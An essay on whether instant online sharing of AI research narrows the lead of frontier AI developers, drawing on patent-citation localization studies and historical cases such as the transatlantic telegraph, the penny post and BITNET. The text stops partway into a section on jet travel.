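# Does instant knowledge diffusion shrink the gap between the AI frontier and its followers?

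## What the gap is and how knowledge crosses it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use specialized chips to train large models, programs that write, code and reason in text, on huge quantities of data. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, produced by a handful of mostly American companies. A follower is a developer or country whose best model is less capable than frontier models. Today's followers include the Chinese AI companies and most developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine what a model does) anyone may download.

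Much of the knowledge behind AI models spreads online almost immediately. A researcher in Beijing can read a paper from California on the day it appears, copy its code and download a rival's open-weight model the same evening. Followers still trail by months rather than days or weeks, so catching up must take more than this. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were about four months behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The delay in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Whether faster and more open sharing would shorten these delays matters to companies that count on a head start and to governments that hope to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

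### Lag and gap

Two different quantities go by the name of "the gap". The catch-up lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between frontier and follower on the same date. With invented scores:

- The frontier scores 100 in January and 110 in July; a follower scores 100 in July.
- The catch-up lag is six months (January to July), and the capability gap in July is 10 points.

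The lag and the gap can change independently. Suppose the frontier had reached 120 by July instead of 110. The follower would still match the January frontier six months late, so the lag would be the same, but the gap would double. A slowdown at the frontier shrinks the gap even if followers learn no faster. So a change in the gap is weak evidence of whether knowledge is spreading more quickly.

Both measures also depend on which models are counted. Epoch AI's index scores released models, so when a leading company keeps a stronger model in-house, followers are further behind the best existing model than the published lag suggests. The lag for a given level of capability is also known only once a follower reaches that level. Until then, the time elapsed is a minimum.

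### Five routes

Economists use the term knowledge spillover for useful knowledge that reaches people who did not pay to produce it. In AI, spillovers reach followers by five main routes, and the internet helps some much more than others.

| Route | What the follower gets | What the internet changes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Methods, results, working software | Delivery takes seconds |
| Open weights | A finished model to run, study and train further | Delivery takes hours at most |
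| A model's outputs | Answers from a stronger model, to use as training data (distillation) | Access is immediate, for as long as the owner allows it |
| People who change jobs | Skill, judgment, memory of what failed | Little: a person still has to move, often across a border |
| News that something is possible | A reason to try | Delivery takes minutes |

The last route may matter a good deal. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares it to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort can pay off and work hard to repeat it. His example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. The team knew of the breakthrough immediately but needed those months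 to work out how to do it.

Job changes are the route that the internet helps least, and it is not clear that they favor followers. Some researchers leave leading companies for smaller ones, such as OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI. Others move the other way, especially from universities to the companies with the most compute (computing power for training, testing and running models). Pay also draws researchers to leading companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Gossip between researchers at rival firms spreads knowledge faster than job changes do, but nobody has a good measure of how much spreads this way.

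### How AI researchers share their work

Most AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Posting early spreads the work and helps researchers claim credit for the idea. The main preprint server, arXiv, received 136,823 new computer science papers in 2025, according to its *Article statistics for 2025*. That is about 375 a day, though not all of them concern AI.

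Code usually goes to GitHub, a website for storing and collaborating on software. GitHub covers nearly all of the high-impact papers in *GitScholar* (2026), a dataset that links activity on the site to AI preprints. Trained models and datasets go to repositories such as the one run by the company Hugging Face (2026), which counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) argues that knowledge passes from research to industry unusually fast for a science because many researchers upload a model at the same time as the paper. The transfer is also easier because university and company engineers use the same software frameworks and need little code to adapt an existing model to a new problem.

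AI researchers now share their work more openly as well as faster. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

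In a small replication study, independent researchers reproduced 5 of 15 papers that shared only data (33%) and 6 of 7 that shared both data and code (86%). Coakley and colleagues apply these rates to the whole literature. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% shared only data, so they estimate that about 64% were reproducible (0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33), up from 28% in 2014. The estimate is rough because the rates come from 22 papers, and the language models checked only whether a paper linked to code, not whether the code ran. An earlier team could run the code from just 48% of 601 computer science papers. Still, the difference between 33% and 86% suggests that a written description often leaves out details that another competent researcher needs to repeat the work.

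What companies choose to publish also limits this open system. The proportion of conference papers with an industry author has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. The industry papers that do appear document their methods at least as thoroughly as academic ones, so the problem is the work that never reaches a conference. Because the frontier developers are companies, their current recipes are what papers and code are least likely to contain.

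### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and send, in a paper, a patent or a program. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing something, or by working beside someone who can do it, and that they find hard to put into words. The distinction goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Medical students can read the symptoms of every disease in a textbook, but they can't use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

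Polanyi accepted that teachers pass on such skills, but he argued that instruction works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out and so discovers what the teacher could not say. On this view, no set of instructions is complete. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that because particular people hold tacit knowledge, experts' time limits how fast it can spread.

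A well-documented example in AI is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company's engineers trained SmolLM3, a small language model. They write that published reports make training look straightforward because those reports cover only what worked. The reports leave out the late nights spent debugging, the sudden spikes in the model's error, and problems like the subtle bug in how SmolLM3's training software divided the model across chips. The engineers restarted one run after a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text; the finished model was trained on 11 trillion. Small-scale tests sometimes failed to predict what would happen at full size. The engineers call training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

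Much of this is tacit only in a loose sense, because it can be put into words, unlike how to balance on a bicycle. The Hugging Face engineers, for example, explained their bug in a public guide. Some of what followers lack cannot be written down, such as the feel for which of a hundred possible experiments deserves the computing time. The rest is knowledge that people have not bothered to write down or that employers prefer to keep private, and it will spread online as soon as somebody publishes it.

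### Absorptive capacity

A follower also needs to be able to use the knowledge that reaches it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) called this ability absorptive capacity and defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. As evidence, they cited psychology research in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than beginners did, and industry research showing that firms that conduct their own research and development make better use of other firms' work. A firm that fails to invest in a field early may therefore be unable to follow it later, however much its competitors publish.

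In AI, the clearest examples are teams that succeeded by building on others' designs. When Alibaba's Qwen team trained its first family of models, it started from the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Moonshot, another Chinese company, based Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. As Hugging Face explains, a team that starts from a proven design benefits from years of other people's experiments and fixes. Anyone could download these designs, yet few went on to build a strong model of their own. Altering a design safely means testing each change before adopting it, because intuition is a poor guide. For example, adding scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material.

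Tests of this kind require chips as well as skill. Cohen and Levinthal used "absorptive capacity" to refer mainly to knowledge, but for AI the term has to cover staff and equipment too. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which Epoch AI interprets as a sign that companies that copy still have to find out what works. Some of the experiments presumably test the companies' own new ideas, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much compute copying requires. Training time is a firmer constraint. Even a follower that fully understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to start a new run lasting perhaps three months, while the leader kept advancing.

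### Convergence or capacity

These considerations support two rival expectations about what happens when knowledge spreads faster and more freely. The first is that followers will close in on the leaders, because finding a method is the expensive part and followers get it for nothing. The second is that followers will not necessarily close in, because free knowledge helps only those who already have the skill and equipment to use it, and it helps the leaders too.

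Programming contests offer some support for convergence. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied a series of contests on hard optimization problems. In the early contests, everyone could see every entry immediately; the organizers later hid all entries for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed phases of the same length. In separate data-science competitions where solutions stayed hidden, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly steady rate, while everyone else's chances fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made, so secrecy gave the leader a growing advantage. But a record advances the frontier, so the 2.3 figure shows that openness speeds up the whole field; it doesn't show whether stragglers catch up. Contestants also don't need a data center, so the contests are a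 fair test of the effect of knowledge alone but a poor guide to an industry that depends on chips.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple formal version of the capacity argument. It writes a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute and *f* is how efficiently that money turns into performance. Better chips raise *f*, and so do algorithms that get more capability from the same compute. A rise in *f* has an access effect, because a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a performance effect, because every developer's existing budget, including the biggest spender's, now buys a better model. If leader and follower share the same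 *f*, the capability gap is *f*(*i*<sub>leader</sub>) − *f*(*i*<sub>follower</sub>), which stays above zero as long as the leader spends more and more spending still buys more performance.

Instant diffusion gives everyone the same *f*. That removes any extra lead a company gets from private methods but doesn't change the difference in spending. Epoch AI similarly argues that when followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, a trick that helps both equally leaves the ratio at ten to one.

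Pilz and colleagues allow for two exceptions to the model, both of which matter for policy. Followers catch up where performance has a ceiling, as they did long ago in reading handwritten digits. The formula also doesn't apply to open weights, because followers get a trained AI model without paying to train it.

If convergence is right, a jump in the speed or openness of communication should shorten the lag for followers in general, including those who start far behind. If capacity decides who benefits, the gains should go mainly to places that already had laboratories and trained people, and leaders should gain too, so the lag barely changes.

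## Patent citations: do ideas still stay close to home?

Anyone can read a published patent, so if followers only needed access to catch up, distance should have little effect on who builds on a patented idea. Economists have tested this with patent records from the 1970s to the 2010s, before and after the internet spread. They look for localization, which means that people use knowledge near where it was produced more than the location of industry explains.

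### Citations as a paper trail

A patent is a property right in the commercial use of an invention. The patent office publishes a document for each patent that lists the inventors' names and home cities, their employer, the date and the technical class. The document also cites earlier patents to distinguish what was already known from what the new patent covers. Applicants must disclose any earlier work they know of, and a government examiner can add more. Peri (2005), in *Determinants of Knowledge Flows and Their Effect on Innovation*, points out that applicants also have a reason not to cite more than necessary, because extra citations narrow what they can claim.

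The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1991 that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, answered that patent citations provide one, though it is incomplete. When an inventor in California cites a patent from Ohio, the idea has probably reached California, and the addresses on the two patents show where it started and where it went.

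### The matched-control test

Counting local citations is not enough, because industries cluster. Many citations to a Stanford semiconductor patent will come from Silicon Valley simply because so many semiconductor engineers live there. Jaffe and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They chose the cited patents: all successful US university applications from 1975 (316 patents) and 1980 (482), plus corporate patents of the same class and year. Some of the corporate patents came from the 200 US firms with the largest research budgets, the rest from other US firms.
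2. They found every patent that cited these by the end of 1989, about 10,000 in all, and noted which were self-citations, where an organization cites its own earlier patent.
3. For each citing patent they picked a control patent with the same technical class and application year and the closest possible grant date, but no link to the cited patent.
4. They compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same country, state or metropolitan area as the cited patent.

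The controls show how much local citation to expect from clustering alone. Anything above that counts as localization.

Here is an invented example. Boston inventors hold some battery patents, and 1,000 later patents from other organizations cite them. Of those, 150 (15%) come from Boston. Among 1,000 control patents, also for batteries and from the same years, 100 (10%) come from Boston. Localization is therefore 5 percentage points. To see whether chance could produce a difference that large, the researcher divides it by its standard error:

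*t* = (0.15 − 0.10) / √[(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 1,000] ≈ 3.4

A value above about 1.6 would be unlikely if citing patents and controls were really equally local, so this result would count as significant.

The real figures for university patents, without self-citations, were as follows:

| Same location as the cited patent | 1975: citing patents | 1975: controls | 1980: citing patents | 1980: controls |
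|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 66.5% | 62.8% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| State | 6.0% | 2.9% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Metropolitan area | 4.3% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

Patents citing the 1980 university group were about six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited, but 93% still came from elsewhere. Corporate patents from 1980 gave similar results. The exception was the 1975 group from the biggest firms, whose citations were localized by metropolitan area but not by state or country. Self-citations are much more local, and including them doubles the same-state share of citations to the big firms' 1980 patents, from 13.6% to 27.3%.

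The test is conservative in one respect, because it counts all clustering of companies as part of the baseline, even though companies may cluster partly to learn from each other.

Jaffe and colleagues also found that localization fades slowly. From the 1975 data, they estimated that the chance of a citation to a university patent coming from the same state falls from 9.7% in the first year or so to 5.3% after ten years. The chance falls from 4.8% to 3.7% for the same metropolitan area and from 67.1% to 64.6% for the same country. The 1980 data showed no such fading, perhaps because they covered too few years. They thought the measured rate was implausibly slow and suspected that examiners, who add many of the earliest citations, had distorted it.

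### Were the controls close enough?

The method's weak point is the choice of controls. The US classification system had about 400 broad classes, each with a three-digit code, and about 100,000 narrow subclasses. Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, argued that the broad classes lump together inventions from different industries. In the battery example, suppose the class covers both lead-acid and lithium cells, and Boston specializes in lithium. If the researcher draws only lithium controls, perhaps 140 of the 1,000 come from Boston. Localization drops to 1 point, *t* falls to about 0.6, and most of the apparent spillover turns out to be specialization.

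When Thompson and Fox-Kean used narrow subclasses on real patents, the state and metropolitan effects disappeared but the country effect remained. Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) replied in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, praising the careful data work but disputing some of its key assumptions and the interpretation of the results. Singh and Marx (2012), in *Geographic Constraints on Knowledge Spillovers*, note that Thompson and Fox-Kean could not match more than two-thirds of their patents at the finest level, and the ones they could match may not be typical. Narrower controls therefore reduce the risk of overstating localization but may leave a small, unrepresentative sample.

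Two later approaches avoid parts of this problem. *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (Thompson, 2006) compared citations that inventors supplied with citations that examiners added to the same patents. Both concern the same invention, so the comparison needs no classification system, and an examiner has no particular reason to favor patents from the inventor's home town. Inventors' citations were 20% more likely than examiners' to match the citing patent's country and, for US inventors, 25% more likely to match its state or metropolitan area. The advantage within the United States faded with time, but national borders remained a barrier.

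*Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Murata, Nakajima and colleagues, 2013) measures localization by distance instead of by state and city boundaries. A boundary test counts an idea that travels a few miles from Manhattan to New Jersey as having left its state, but not one that travels from San Diego to San Francisco. Using distance, the paper found localization even with fine controls, and the result held for most technology classes unless hidden biases in the controls were extremely large.

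The country effect therefore appears in every version of the test. Evidence for localization within the United States depends more on the method, but it appears in both of the designs that rely least on the disputed boundaries and classes.

### Did the internet weaken localization?

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, using US patents from 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006. They followed citations to each year's patents for ten years (until May 2015 for the 2006 group) and left out self-citations. Each group had between 38,160 and 80,495 cited patents, compared with 2,724 in Thompson and Fox-Kean's sample. They also used four sets of control patents, matched with increasing strictness. The loosest controls came from the same broad class as the citing patent. The strictest had to match the citing patent's exact subclass and also share a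 subclass with the cited patent, which directly addresses Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection.

The table gives the share of citing patents from the same place as the cited patent, followed by the share of the strictest controls.

| Year of cited patents | Same country | Same state | Same metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 66.4% vs 61.3% | 9.6% vs 8.7% | 8.1% vs 7.3% |
| 1986 | 71.2% vs 58.5% | 10.7% vs 7.6% | 8.7% vs 5.9% |
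| 1996 | 77.0% vs 58.1% | 15.0% vs 10.7% | 11.9% vs 8.1% |
| 2006 | 78.0% vs 58.1% | 18.3% vs 12.5% | 14.1% vs 9.4% |

For the 1976 group, the differences between citing patents and controls at the state and metropolitan levels are under one point and not statistically significant, as Thompson and Fox-Kean found. From 1986 on, every difference is significant. Localization grew between the 1976 and 2006 groups, while communication became faster and cheaper. The difference rose from 5 points to 20 at the country level, from 0.9 to 5.8 at the state level and from 0.7 to 4.7 at the metropolitan level.

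The country column combines two opposite changes. The share of controls from the United States fell because more of the world was inventing, while the share of citations to American patents that came from Americans rose.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the rise in localization to the internet. The state difference, as a fraction of the citing patents' own rate, was 9% for the 1976 group, 29% for 1986, 29% for 1996 and 32% for 2006. Most of the rise had therefore happened by the 1986 group, whose citations date from 1986 to 1995, before most people were online. By the same measure, the country difference was 8%, 18%, 25% and 26%, so its rise also slowed at the end. The data are strong evidence that the internet did not eliminate localization, but much weaker evidence that the internet increased it.

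Kwon and colleagues checked whether an increase in low-quality patents could explain the trend, since minor inventions might interest only people nearby. When they kept only the most-cited tenth of patents, the differences still grew, although the state result for 1996 was no longer significant against the strictest controls. California accounts for much of the growth within the country. Its same-state difference rose from 3.7 to 13.4 points, compared with a rise from 0.3 to 2.4 in the rest of the country.

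They offer several possible causes without testing them. Good ideas may have become harder to find, firms may use dense webs of patents to keep competitors out, and a few large firms may now produce more of the patents. None of these has much to do with communication. The internet may have made it easier for ideas to spread while something else had a larger opposite effect, and a comparison of four groups cannot separate the two.

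Other researchers have found the opposite trend. Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen (2011) found that foreign inventors' delay in citing a patent, relative to domestic inventors', shrank between 1975 and 1999. *It's a Small(er) World* (Johnson, 2006) found that distance mattered less over time for citations between US biotechnology patents. These results can be consistent with the cohort figures. Griffith and colleagues measured how quickly citations arrive, and foreigners could be citing American work sooner while still making up a smaller share of those who cite it. Speed is the more relevant measure for catch-up. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the cohort study, reports that the decline may have been reversing by the end of the 1990s.

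### Borders and distance

People in the same country are closer together on average, so a country effect might just be a distance effect. Singh and Marx separated the two using about 4 million citations between firms to 631,586 US patents from 1975 to 2004. They added pairs of patents with no citation between them, for a total of 13.7 million pairs. They then estimated how the chance of a citation depends jointly on whether the two patents share a country, state or metropolitan area, how many miles separate the inventors, and how similar the technologies are.

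Borders mattered even with distance held constant. In the late 1970s, being in the same country made a citation 1.42 times as likely, other things equal. By 2000–2004 that ratio had risen to 1.66, while the ratio for being in the same state had fallen from 1.38 to 1.15.

A state border effect is surprising because Americans cross state lines freely, so Singh and Marx looked for a flaw in the finding. One of their tests covered only metropolitan areas that straddle a state line, such as Cincinnati, which extends from Ohio into Kentucky and Indiana. In these areas, 87.2% of citations were within the same state, compared with 82.8% of controls. The difference is small but real, and nobody has explained it well.

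Singh and Marx found that the state effect fell over time, while Kwon and colleagues found that same-state citation increased. These findings may be compatible, because Singh and Marx also found that citations dropped off slightly faster with distance in later years. Inventors may have drawn more on people near them and less on people who merely lived in the same state. The two studies' findings on countries agree.

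Singh and Marx also compared inventors' citations with examiners' for recent patents. After controlling for distance and technology, they found a strong preference for American patents among inventors and none among examiners. This makes it less likely that the country effect is a quirk of the patent office. They still could not rule out that American inventors had specialized in ways the technical classes do not capture.

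### Which ideas travel farthest

The average hides large differences between fields and places. Peri studied 1.5 million patents and 4.5 million citations across 147 regions of Europe and North America from 1975 to 1996. He measured how often a typical patent in one region cites patents from a second region, relative to how often patents in that second region cite each other. He interpreted the ratio as the share of the second region's knowledge that the first has learned.

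In Peri's model, each barrier reduces the remaining knowledge flow by a fixed percentage. Crossing the first regional border leaves e<sup>−1.57</sup>, or 21%, of the original flow. Crossing into a region that is not a neighbor leaves 72% of that, or 15%, and crossing a national border leaves 83% of the remainder, or about 12%. A change of language reduces what remains by another 19%, and each thousand kilometers reduces it by about 3%. Overall, Peri finds that about 20% of the average region's knowledge leaves the region and 9% leaves the country. Borders and distance reduce trade in goods four to five times as much as they reduce knowledge flows.

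Computing was the least local field. Close to 40% of computing knowledge left its region, compared with less than 19% for chemicals, and 25% left both its country and its language area. Knowledge from leading regions also traveled farther. The 20 regions that spent the most on research accounted for 60% of all research spending. At least 56% of their knowledge crossed a regional border, compared with about 20% for the average region, and about a quarter reached places 10,000 kilometers away, compared with 7.5% for the average region.

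AI is a computing field with a few dominant centers, so Peri's results suggest that its ideas should spread unusually widely. But in the cohort study, the country-level difference between citing patents and the strictest controls in computers and communications grew from 8 points for 1976 to 19 for 2006, much like the average for all fields. Computing knowledge may have started out more global than other knowledge and still become more concentrated at home, at least in the United States.

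Peri also found that differences in technical specialty reduce knowledge flows far more than any border does. Two regions with no overlap in their specialties exchange only about 5% as much knowledge as two regions with identical ones, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity. The study also offers some support for convergence, because knowledge flows more strongly from research-intensive regions to less intensive ones than between equals, and it raises patenting where it arrives. Peri estimated that a 10% increase in the outside research a region can draw on raises its patenting by 4% to 5%, compared with 6% to 8% for the same increase in its own research.

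### From patents to AI

Citations are an imperfect record even of patented ideas. Alcacer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows*, found that examiners insert two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. An inventor may never have seen those earlier patents. Inventors may also strategically leave out a patent they did use. If these errors are unrelated to geography, they make localization look weaker than it is, as Jaffe and colleagues argued. But strategic omissions may be related to geography, since a firm might be most careful to omit patents from the rivals it knows best.

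Much knowledge never appears in a patent, because much basic research does not qualify and firms often prefer secrecy. When Jaffe and colleagues wrote, US law did not allow patents on algorithms or computer programs as such, which would have excluded most of what AI researchers now publish. Kwon and colleagues leave open-source software to future research and note that copying in the informal economy produces no citations.

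AI researchers share their work mainly through preprints and code, which differ from patents in ways that should weaken localization. An author who cites a preprint gives up no legal rights, so they have less reason to leave a source out. Code and open weights are also easier to use than a patent, because a follower can run them without working out how to build the invention. Followers don't need a patent license to try an idea from a typical AI paper.

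But patents were already public documents, and by the time of the 2006 group anyone with a connection could search them online. Inventors still drew disproportionately on work from nearby, for reasons other than access to documents. Those reasons may have included conversation, hiring, shared customers or a better sense of which of thousands of patents deserved attention. AI has similar local advantages. Many leading researchers live around San Francisco and talk to each other, and a team in Hangzhou or Paris misses those conversations.

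All this is only indirect evidence about the catch-up lag. Citation tests can show that nearby inventors use an idea more than distant ones do, but the lag depends on the fastest follower, and a distant rival needs only one capable team to use the idea. Even if 80% of the patents that build on an American invention are American, the remaining 20% could include patents from a foreign competitor that matched the leader within months.

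## Faster post, telegraph, jets and computer networks

Patent citations from 1976 to 2006 can't isolate the internet's effect because so much else changed in those years. Economists have found cleaner evidence in four earlier changes that made communication cheaper or faster. Britain cut its postage rates in 1840, a telegraph cable linked Britain and the United States in 1866, jets replaced propeller aircraft around 1960, and American universities joined an early computer network in the 1980s. Each change either came at an unpredictable time or helped some places more than others, so researchers can compare periods or places to estimate its effect.

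The four changes moved different things. The telegraph carried news, such as the current price of cotton, which a merchant could act on at once. Letters and the computer network carried text and data about research, which help only people with the skill to use them. Jets carried people, who brought knowledge they had never written down.

### News: the transatlantic telegraph

Before the transatlantic cable, news crossed the ocean by steamship in one to three weeks, depending on the weather. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) uses the cotton trade to measure the effect of this delay. Newspapers in New York and Liverpool printed daily cotton prices, along with the latest news from across the Atlantic and the date it had left, so Steinwender could work out what merchants knew on each of 604 working days between July 1865 and July 1867. The cable opened on July 28, 1866,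 and cut the average delay from ten working days to 1.3.

Merchants could not have planned for that date. A cable had snapped in 1857, another had worked for only three weeks in 1858, and a third had broken in 1865, so few people expected the next one to succeed. Steinwender also used smaller accidents, such as bad weather that delayed ships and failures of the new cable. Each extra day of delay raised the variance of the price difference between the two cities by about 23%. The estimate falls to 15%, and becomes less certain, when she separates these daily accidents from the one-time arrival of the cable.

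In her most direct test, she compares how New York prices responded to older and newer Liverpool prices. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price that had just arrived by ship, about ten days old. They did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York knew yet. After the cable opened, New York prices followed the previous day's Liverpool price, and the ten-day-old price no longer mattered.

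On September 30, 1865, demand from cotton mills began to push the Liverpool price of cotton up from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound. The ship that reached New York on October 2 carried Liverpool prices from September 23. News of the increase arrived on October 9, and New York prices rose the same day as exporters hurried to ship more.

With the cable in place, the average price difference fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93%. Average daily exports rose by 37%. Steinwender estimates the total gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of it came from better timing of shipments and the rest from more trade.

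After the cable opened, a 10% rise in the latest known Liverpool price raised the New York price by about 7%, while the effect in the other direction was under 1%. Steinwender attributes this difference to the fact that exporters in New York decided how much to ship. Liverpool importers still had to send their orders by mail, so they relied on agents in New York who could respond to conditions there.

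Neither city was catching up with the other in skill. The merchants already had suppliers, ships and buyers, and the cotton exchanges gave them the telegraphed prices for free. They lacked only the latest price, so faster delivery removed most of the problem. Other economists have argued that the telegraph also helped countries adopt each other's production methods, but that can't be tested with two years of cotton prices.

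### Letters: the penny post

Before 1840, British postage rose with distance, and the recipient usually paid. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, roughly 10% to 20% of a professor's daily wage. On January 10, 1840, the Post Office began charging one penny for a letter of up to half an ounce sent anywhere in the country, which cut the price of the three-sheet letter to two pence. The number of letters rose from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840 and 312 million in 1850. The reform did not make letters travel faster, although higher volumes led to more frequent deliveries.

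*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) measured how Britain's switch to uniform postage in 1840 affected science. It used 389 articles that authors living in Britain published between 1830 and 1849 in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the country's leading scientific journal. Authors at that time cited people by name instead of particular publications, so the researchers traced where each cited scientist lived. The new rate cut prices most between towns where postage had been most expensive. If postage had been holding back the exchange of ideas, citations between those towns should have risen the most.

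The comparison allows for how much each town published and how often others cited it in each decade. The main estimates were:

- Before the reform, citations between two towns were proportional to (old postage)<sup>−1.20</sup>, so a pair with 10% higher postage had about 11% fewer citations.
- After the reform, they were proportional to (old postage)<sup>−0.36</sup>, so the same pair had about 3% fewer.

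The reform therefore removed about 70% of the penalty (0.84 / 1.20). Hanlon and colleagues think the rest reflects other effects of distance. The 70% is uncertain because few pairs of towns had any citations between them, and the margin of error runs from a small part of the penalty to all of it. But the effect holds in a stricter test that compares each pair of towns only with itself before and after 1840.

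Cheap letters could have made it easier for scientists to hear about distant work and to discuss ideas while developing them. Citations can't separate these two effects, but some scientists stressed the second. John Henslow, a professor and Charles Darwin's mentor, used the post to organize farming experiments in Suffolk. He sent out 100 copies of printed instructions, and wrote that the scheme involved him in a correspondence he could never have kept up without the penny post. Even with written instructions, the project needed a good deal of discussion.

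Hanlon and colleagues also looked at patents. For each town in England and Wales, they calculated how much easier the reform had made it to write to other towns, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. A town whose access improved by one standard deviation more than another's produced 2.2% to 3.3% more patents. This evidence is weaker than the citation evidence because the effect is significant only at the 10% level, and it is smaller and not significant without controls for factors such as population. Other ways of measuring access give larger effects.

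The study doesn't show whether weaker places caught up. Postage fell most for remote towns, but a remote town could have excellent scientists. Hanlon and colleagues also left London out of the patent analysis because it produced far more patents than anywhere else, so the results can't show whether it moved further ahead. They suspect that scientists gained more than most people, partly because a third of British men and half of women could not read in 1840. People who couldn't read lacked the basic absorptive capacity to benefit directly from cheap letters.

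### Text and data: BITNET

BITNET was a computer network that let universities exchange email and files before the public internet existed. It began in May 1981 with the City University of New York and Yale, and grew to 66 members by 1984 and 225 by 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities, it recorded year by year whether the two had written a paper together.

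They then compared pairs in which both universities had joined BITNET with pairs in which at least one had not. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 pairs write a paper together before joining and 3.5 do afterward, while the rate among unconnected pairs rises from 2 to 2.5. The estimated effect of BITNET is the difference between the increases, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 pair per 1,000. In the real data, joining BITNET raised collaboration by 40% to 50%.

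Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three tiers of 90 by how much research funding they had received from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Middle-tier universities gained the most, largely by working with top-tier ones, even though pairs of top-tier universities had the most research to share. The effect was greatest when the two universities were close together, even though distant pairs saved the most on travel and phone calls. Agrawal and Goldfarb reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2008.

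They suggest that the network let researchers divide the work. A top university might win the grant and run the expensive equipment, then send the data to a middle-tier university for analysis. Location mattered because ideas for joint projects often come from unplanned conversations. Email then made projects that had begun in person easier to carry out.

The explanation fits the pattern, but the data don't show who did which task. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that email may instead have made it easier to check on a partner's work, or to find people with the same interests. The second alternative is hard to reconcile with the results, since matching people by interest should have helped distant universities most. Universities also chose when to join the network, and those that were already expanding their research might have joined early and collaborated more anyway.

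It is also unclear how far the middle tier caught up. The study measures joint papers in journals whose total output did not grow, so it shows a shift toward collaboration but gives little evidence of whether middle-tier universities were producing work as good as their partners'. The lowest tier was not among those that gained most, which suggests that universities needed a certain level of skill and equipment before the network was much use to them.

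Patent data support the same conclusion. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after their universities joined BITNET. Most of the increase came from new teams, and the patents were closely related to science. They found no effect on company inventors without university ties, who may have lacked either the scientific knowledge to benefit or access to the network.

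### People: the jet age

If meetings matter as much as the BITNET results suggest, faster travel should also help knowledge spread. Pauly and Stipanicic (2021), in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, tested this with American airline timetables and company patents from around 1951 to 1966. Over this period, the shortest travel time from New York to San Francisco fell from 11 hours to 5 hours 35 minutes, and travel time between cities more than 2,000 km apart fell by 41% on average. Aircraft carried less than 0.1% of the country's freight in 1964, so jets moved people and hardly any goods.

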